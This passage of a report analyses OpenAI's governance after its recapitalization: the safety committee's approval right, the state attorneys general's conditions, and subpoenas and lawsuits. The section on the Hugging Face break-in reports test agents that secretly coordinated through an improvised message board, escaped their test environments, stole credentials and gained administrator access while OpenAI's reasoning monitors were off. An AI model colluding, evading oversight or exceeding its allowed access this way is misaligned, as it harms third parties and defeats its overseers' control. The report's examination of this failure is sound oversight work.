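The committee belongs to the Foundation, so it has no automatic authority over the PBC's employees. The two organizations therefore had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. Under the California Attorney General's terms, OpenAI must send the state a copy of the contract and any material amendments.

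OpenAI has not published the contract. The California terms describe the approval right as "consistent with current practice" before the recapitalization and refer to an unpublished September 2024 resolution of the Foundation's board. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the PBC must wait for the committee to approve a release or may go ahead unless the committee objects. In the second case, a dangerous model could be released because the committee was too busy to act.

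As the committee's chair, Kolter can observe meetings of the PBC's board and its committees. He must receive everything the PBC's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety and security, so they can't keep safety information from him. The arrangement helps much less if managers don't tell the directors about a problem.

### The delays Kolter described

Kolter was guarded about the committee's record at first. In O'Brien's *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel...* (2025), an interview published days after the deal closed, he said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. He declined to say whether it had ever held up a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

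He was more forthcoming on 12 May 2026, when he testified at the trial in *Musk v. Altman*. Besides the two formal requests for a delay, he described many other times when the committee had delayed a model by asking for more data before its final review. According to Not For Private Gain, he testified that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

This is good evidence that the committee's review can delay a product. It's harder to tell how much the delays improved safety, since the public doesn't know when or why they happened. Kolter's description would fit both a three-day wait for a test result and a three-month wait for a serious repair. The lack of pushback might mean that OpenAI respects the committee, or that the committee hasn't yet asked for anything very expensive. Whitmer worried that part-time directors might lack the courage to block a product worth billions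 of dollars.

### What counts as a safety question

Both the mission-only rule and the committee's approval right depend on what "safety and security" means, and OpenAI has not published a definition. Kolter takes a broad view. He told O'Brien that his concerns included AI agents accidentally leaking data, AI helping with bioweapons or cyberattacks, and harm to users' mental health. Whitmer thought that the committee could arguably decide what falls within its own authority. The mission-only rule gives this view some support, because it treats all the committee's actions and decisions as safety and security matters.

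Even on that reading, someone has to bring a question to the committee, and the PBC's managers will often be the first to decide whether it concerns safety or only business. For example, OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon in February 2026, and Not For Private Gain has asked whether the committee reviewed it. The directors had to ignore the revenue if the deal was a safety or security matter, but could consider it if the deal was an ordinary sale. OpenAI could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing the part of the contract that defines the committee's approval right.

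### Who does the committee's work

The committee's members are all part-time. When the recapitalization closed, they were Kolter, D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone (a retired general who led US Cyber Command) and Nicole Seligman (a former Sony executive). Christiano joined them in September 2026. That month, Not For Private Gain reported no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. Whitmer had told 80,000 Hours that leaving the job to a few volunteer directors would be "a big failure mode", and Wiblin thought dozens of advisers and staff would not be excessive.

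Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). They build guardrails, test models for dangerous abilities and train them to act in line with human values. But if the committee has no staff of its own, it must rely heavily on these employees to tell it whether the company's safety work is good enough.

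In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring systems from inside the company. The committee could use their findings to check what OpenAI's own teams report, but someone working for the committee would still need to study those findings and press the company about them.

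Jennings required the PBC to give the Foundation operational support and access to research, intellectual property, AI models and employees. The two organizations were to set out the details in a Support and Services Agreement. Under the California Attorney General's terms, the PBC provides all this free of charge, within reason, and the Foundation's board decides any disagreement about what the Foundation needs. The PBC also can't end the agreement without the Foundation's written consent. Whitmer thought the committee could use the agreement to borrow PBC employees, or to obtain models and computing power for its own tests.

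OpenAI has not published this agreement either. Not For Private Gain rated the PBC "potentially noncompliant" with the condition, citing the Foundation's lack of oversight staff and a chief executive. However, the PBC has to supply what the Foundation reasonably requires, and there is no public sign that it has refused a request. If the Foundation's directors have never asked for staff to oversee the PBC, the failure is theirs rather than the PBC's. The overlap between the boards makes it more likely that they never asked, because most of them also run the company that would have to pay for the staff.

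Taylor, who called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" at the Musk trial, may not think it needs such staff. His description fits its hiring so far. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and the ones OpenAI has announced work on grants and general operations. The Foundation's website presents its work as three programs, one of which, AI resilience, supports technical ways to reduce AI's risks. The grants may well do good, but they don't give Kolter anyone to check a model before he decides whether to hold it back.

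## What Delaware can enforce, and the Hugging Face investigation

Jennings can try to make the Foundation's directors oversee the PBC if they neglect that duty. Her conditions give her regular information about OpenAI and advance notice of a few important changes. But to stop OpenAI from doing something, she would have to persuade a judge.

### The powers Jennings kept

The California Attorney General's memorandum sets out these powers in detail, and Not For Private Gain matched them to paragraphs 15 to 18 of Delaware's statement:

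- Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee are available to meet the Attorney General's office twice a year. Senior PBC staff are available every quarter, or more often if needed.
- The Foundation gives at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission or a material cut in the rights of Class N stock.
- The Attorney General can hire experts to review those changes, and the Foundation pays their reasonable costs.
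- The PBC publishes a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

Jennings can also go to court. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain judged that her authority over the business had narrowed because the Foundation now controls less of it. But the group thought she might watch OpenAI more closely in practice, since with the scheduled meetings she no longer has to decide to start asking questions.

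Before each meeting, OpenAI agrees on an agenda with the state and supplies "timely information about its operations". The California terms set no deadline for reporting a safety failure, and Not For Private Gain's comparison lists none for Delaware. If a failure occurred the day after a quarterly meeting, the state might not learn of it for almost three months unless OpenAI chose to report it sooner.

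Jennings required OpenAI's PBC to report publicly every year, which is more than state law requires. Under the Delaware Code, a PBC can wait two years between statements on its public benefit, and it must publish them or use an outside standard only if its certificate or bylaws require it. Jennings's published terms don't require an outside standard either. As of early September 2026, the PBC had not published its first report, which Not For Private Gain expected in late October, around the anniversary of the recapitalization. The group wanted the report to cover how OpenAI tells the Safety and Security Committee about security incidents, and to give figures for the committee's staff and funding that readers could compare from year to year.

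### How a change of mission could end up in court

If the PBC's directors wanted to replace "benefits all of humanity" in the company's mission with "benefits its users", they would need the Foundation's written approval. The Foundation would have to notify the Attorney General at least 21 days before approving the change.

Under California's terms, the notice period doesn't start until the notice includes all the material facts, and a notice that arrives after 5 p.m. counts from the next business day. If the Foundation sent a complete notice at 6 p.m. on Friday, 5 March 2027, it would count as filed on Monday, 8 March, and the Foundation could consent on 29 March at the earliest.

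Jennings could use those three weeks to hire experts and question the directors. She could also object that the new wording would break a separate condition requiring the PBC and the Foundation to have the same mission. The Foundation could avoid that conflict by changing its own mission too, but its directors would find that even harder to defend, because they have a special duty to advance the charity's goals.

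Jennings can't veto the change, so if the Foundation's board went ahead, she would have to ask a judge, most likely in the Court of Chancery, to block it. She could cite *Oberly* to argue that the directors have no power to endanger the charity's purpose. She would have a strong case if the change made the mission about benefiting OpenAI's customers instead of humanity. If the directors had only tidied the wording, a judge would probably defer to them.

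Three weeks is a short time to prepare such a case, given that Jennings took a year to review the recapitalization. But stopping a change before it happens is much easier than undoing it after investors have bought shares on the new terms.

This procedure suits a change of mission because the directors must make that change in a formal, dated document. They don't have to notify the state before running a dangerous test.

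### A statement compared with a contract

California has a signed contract under which the Superior Court in San Francisco settles disputes and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. If the PBC refused to publish an annual report, Bonta could sue for breach of contract without proving that the refusal endangered the charity's purpose.

A weakness of the contract, however, is that it names only the Foundation and the Attorney General as parties. OpenAI's lawyer signed it for the Foundation. Many of the promises are about what the PBC will do, so Bonta might have to sue the Foundation for failing to make the PBC keep them.

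Jennings issued her Statement of No Objection on her own, after OpenAI made the commitments she wanted. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI bound by both states' terms. But a judge might be less willing to treat an official's explanation for not suing as a contract. Jennings would therefore probably rely on other law as well.

The attorney general's most useful tool would be her authority over charities, which lets her hold the Foundation's directors to their duties, including in how they use their power over the PBC. Not For Private Gain reasoned that she could intervene if they failed to remove PBC directors who undermined the mission, or if the safety committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Some of the conditions are also in the PBC's certificate, which binds the company regardless of how a court treats her statement.

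In theory, Jennings could also withdraw the statement and challenge the recapitalization itself. That threat weakens with time, because investors have put much more money into OpenAI since the deal closed, and a judge would be reluctant to take apart the company they had paid for.

The legal form may matter less than whether Jennings is willing to sue. She told the Financial Times in October 2025 that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". Zvi thought the control terms had "real teeth" but doubted that she would take legal action when OpenAI failed to act in the public interest.

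Few other people could sue in the Delaware attorney general's place. While the PBC is private, stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty only if they own at least 2% of its shares, individually or together, under Section 367 of the Delaware Code, *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023). The minimum also applies to "any other type of action" to enforce that duty, so stockholders can't avoid it by filing a different kind of claim.

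The Foundation and Microsoft each own far more than 2%. But most of the Foundation's directors would have to consider suing a board they sit on, and Microsoft has little reason to complain that OpenAI cares too much about profit. A smaller stockholder could argue that the 2% minimum doesn't apply to the mission-only rule, which forbids weighing other interests against the mission on safety questions. The argument is plausible, but suing would be expensive and the stockholder might lose.

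Outsiders would have even more trouble enforcing the states' conditions. California's terms apply only to the two parties that made the agreement. A company that OpenAI harmed might still sue for its own losses under ordinary law.

### Jennings's "three independent directors"

Jennings described her powers more boldly in June 2026, in the Washington Blade's *Del. AG Jennings seeks third term touting LGBTQ support, decline in crime*. "We are in the boardroom," she said, and spoke of three "independent directors who report to us several times a year". The Blade wrote that she and Bonta had appointed the directors.

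The published conditions don't provide for any such directors. The Delaware Department of Justice announced that at least two Foundation directors would stay off the PBC's board, but when Jennings gave the interview, Zico Kolter was the only one who wasn't on it. The PBC must have a majority of independent directors, but the Foundation appoints them and their duties are to the company. The conditions don't give the state a seat or an observer on either board.

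Jennings may have meant the members of the Mission & Strategy Committee, who are supposed to meet her office twice a year. Adding the quarterly meetings with PBC staff makes six a year, which fits "several times". But meeting regularly with people from the boardroom is very different from being in it, because those people can leave things out.

She had better grounds for telling the Blade that she could "go after OpenAI" if it fell short. By then, AI agents at OpenAI had been secretly exchanging messages for weeks. The content of the state's meetings is confidential, so the public can't tell whether anyone had told her about the messages.

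### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain compiled the main facts from OpenAI's reports, outside investigations and the press. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Over a weekend they took more than 17,000 actions, stole internal credentials and copied several private code repositories. Agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research systems.

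OpenAI had several chances to stop this. The agents began using an improvised message board on 12 May, and a team at the company noticed it that month but didn't understand what it meant. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later.

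Hugging Face reported the attack to the police and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI did not realize that its models were responsible until then, about a week after the attack. It later acknowledged that the monitors it uses to check agents' reasoning had not been running on these tests. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

Not For Private Gain thinks the break-in calls into question two of the states' conditions: the mission-only rule and the safety committee's oversight of how OpenAI develops models. It rated the PBC "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule, arguing that OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided the attack.

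That is good evidence of carelessness, but Jennings would need more to prove a breach. The mission-only rule limits what directors may consider, and employees appear to have made the decisions in the public timeline. If an engineer restarted the tests on 7 July to keep a product on schedule and no director knew, the directors would not have put profit ahead of safety, because they would not have considered the question. Jennings would then have to argue that they had failed to supervise the company. She would have a much clearer case if they had known about the crashed server and let the tests continue to avoid delaying a launch.

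A less prominent condition may also apply. OpenAI promised to keep taking measures to reduce risks "to teens and others" from developing AI as well as from releasing it. Not For Private Gain assessed this promise mainly by OpenAI's treatment of minors, but Hugging Face is surely one of the "others". However, "measures" could mean almost anything, and OpenAI could cite the server it patched on 4 July as an example.

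OpenAI has not disclosed whether it told the safety committee that agents had previously escaped their test environments, or whether the committee had any say in restarting the tests. The company announced that the committee would oversee its investigation. That is the committee's job, but it means Kolter and his colleagues are overseeing an inquiry into events they might have been expected to prevent.

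### Subpoenas from three states

Alabama has no special authority over OpenAI, but it acted early. Its attorney general, Steve Marshall, announced a subpoena in August 2026, the same month a group of states wrote to OpenAI demanding transparency. He wanted to know whether the company had broken Alabama law by failing to make its products safe.

Bonta opened his own investigation in September. On 1 October he announced that he had served a subpoena seeking more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* described the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry that included the Hugging Face attack. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los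 Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

Delaware's investigation became public between those two steps. On 2 November, Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Jennings's department had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena.

With a subpoena, Jennings can demand particular records instead of relying on what OpenAI brings to a meeting. The most useful would be the minutes of both boards and the safety committee from May to July, any staff warnings to Kolter, and whatever OpenAI wrote down about restarting the tests on 7 July. These records could show whether the directors knew about the problem and what they considered.

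Her options depend on which law she uses. Her charity powers would let her pursue the Foundation's directors for failing to oversee the PBC. Under consumer-protection law, she would more likely look at whether OpenAI had misled customers about safety, which has little to do with the conditions she set in 2025.

Her office may also have to pay for technical experts. Under California's version of the terms, the Foundation pays for experts only when they review a change that requires 21 days' notice, and a break-in isn't such a change.

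California could also try its AI safety statute, SB 53, under which a developer that breaks its own published safety framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Not For Private Gain pointed out, however, that the framework OpenAI wrote to comply with SB 53 mostly covers models it has released to outside users, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test.

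The subpoena shows that Jennings was willing to do more than hold meetings, but it doesn't yet refute Zvi's prediction, which was about whether she would take OpenAI to court.

### An election during the investigation

Jennings was also running for a third term. Dwayne Bensing, a civil rights lawyer who challenged her in the Democratic primary, said that OpenAI's new structure gave the public less protection from dangerous AI agents than the old nonprofit had. He also argued that her office scrutinized corporations too lightly.

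In August 2026 a group called The Statehouse Fund began a $500,000 campaign to support Jennings. *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* (Baker, 2026) traced the money to Public First Action, a national political group that had given the fund $525,000. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, reported giving Public First Action $40 million since February. The ads praised Jennings for her lawsuits against the Trump administration and did not appear to mention AI.

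Bensing told his supporters the campaign showed Jennings "cozying up" to companies she should be regulating. Her campaign manager, Carter Gramiak, called this "cornball rhetoric" and described The Statehouse Fund as "a pro-regulation group". He suggested it backed Jennings because she wanted guardrails on AI, and credited her with the safety duty in OpenAI's new structure. Anthropic's spokeswoman told Baker that Public First Action could not use the company's money to influence an election. Bensing asked why Anthropic had not then given the money to a charity that stays out of politics.

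The sum was large for Delaware, slightly more than the roughly $475,000 that Jennings's own campaign had spent that year or still had in the bank, and four times Bensing's $125,000. But the fund started spending ten months after Jennings settled the terms of the restructuring, so its spending can't have influenced them. Any bias from Anthropic's money is more likely to be against OpenAI, which could try to dismiss an investigation as a favor to its competitor.

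Mike Houghton, a Wilmington lawyer and friend of Jennings, put $246,000 into another group, which he said was spending about $150,000 on her behalf. He had once done limited legal work for OpenAI, but told Baker that he had no part in the restructuring talks and that OpenAI had given the group nothing. Baker reported no evidence that either group's spending had affected Jennings's decisions about the company.

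Jennings easily won the primary on 15 September. Her Republican opponent in the general election was Dave Graham, an Army veteran who had entered the race in late August. The election was on 3 November, the day after Baker reported the subpoena.
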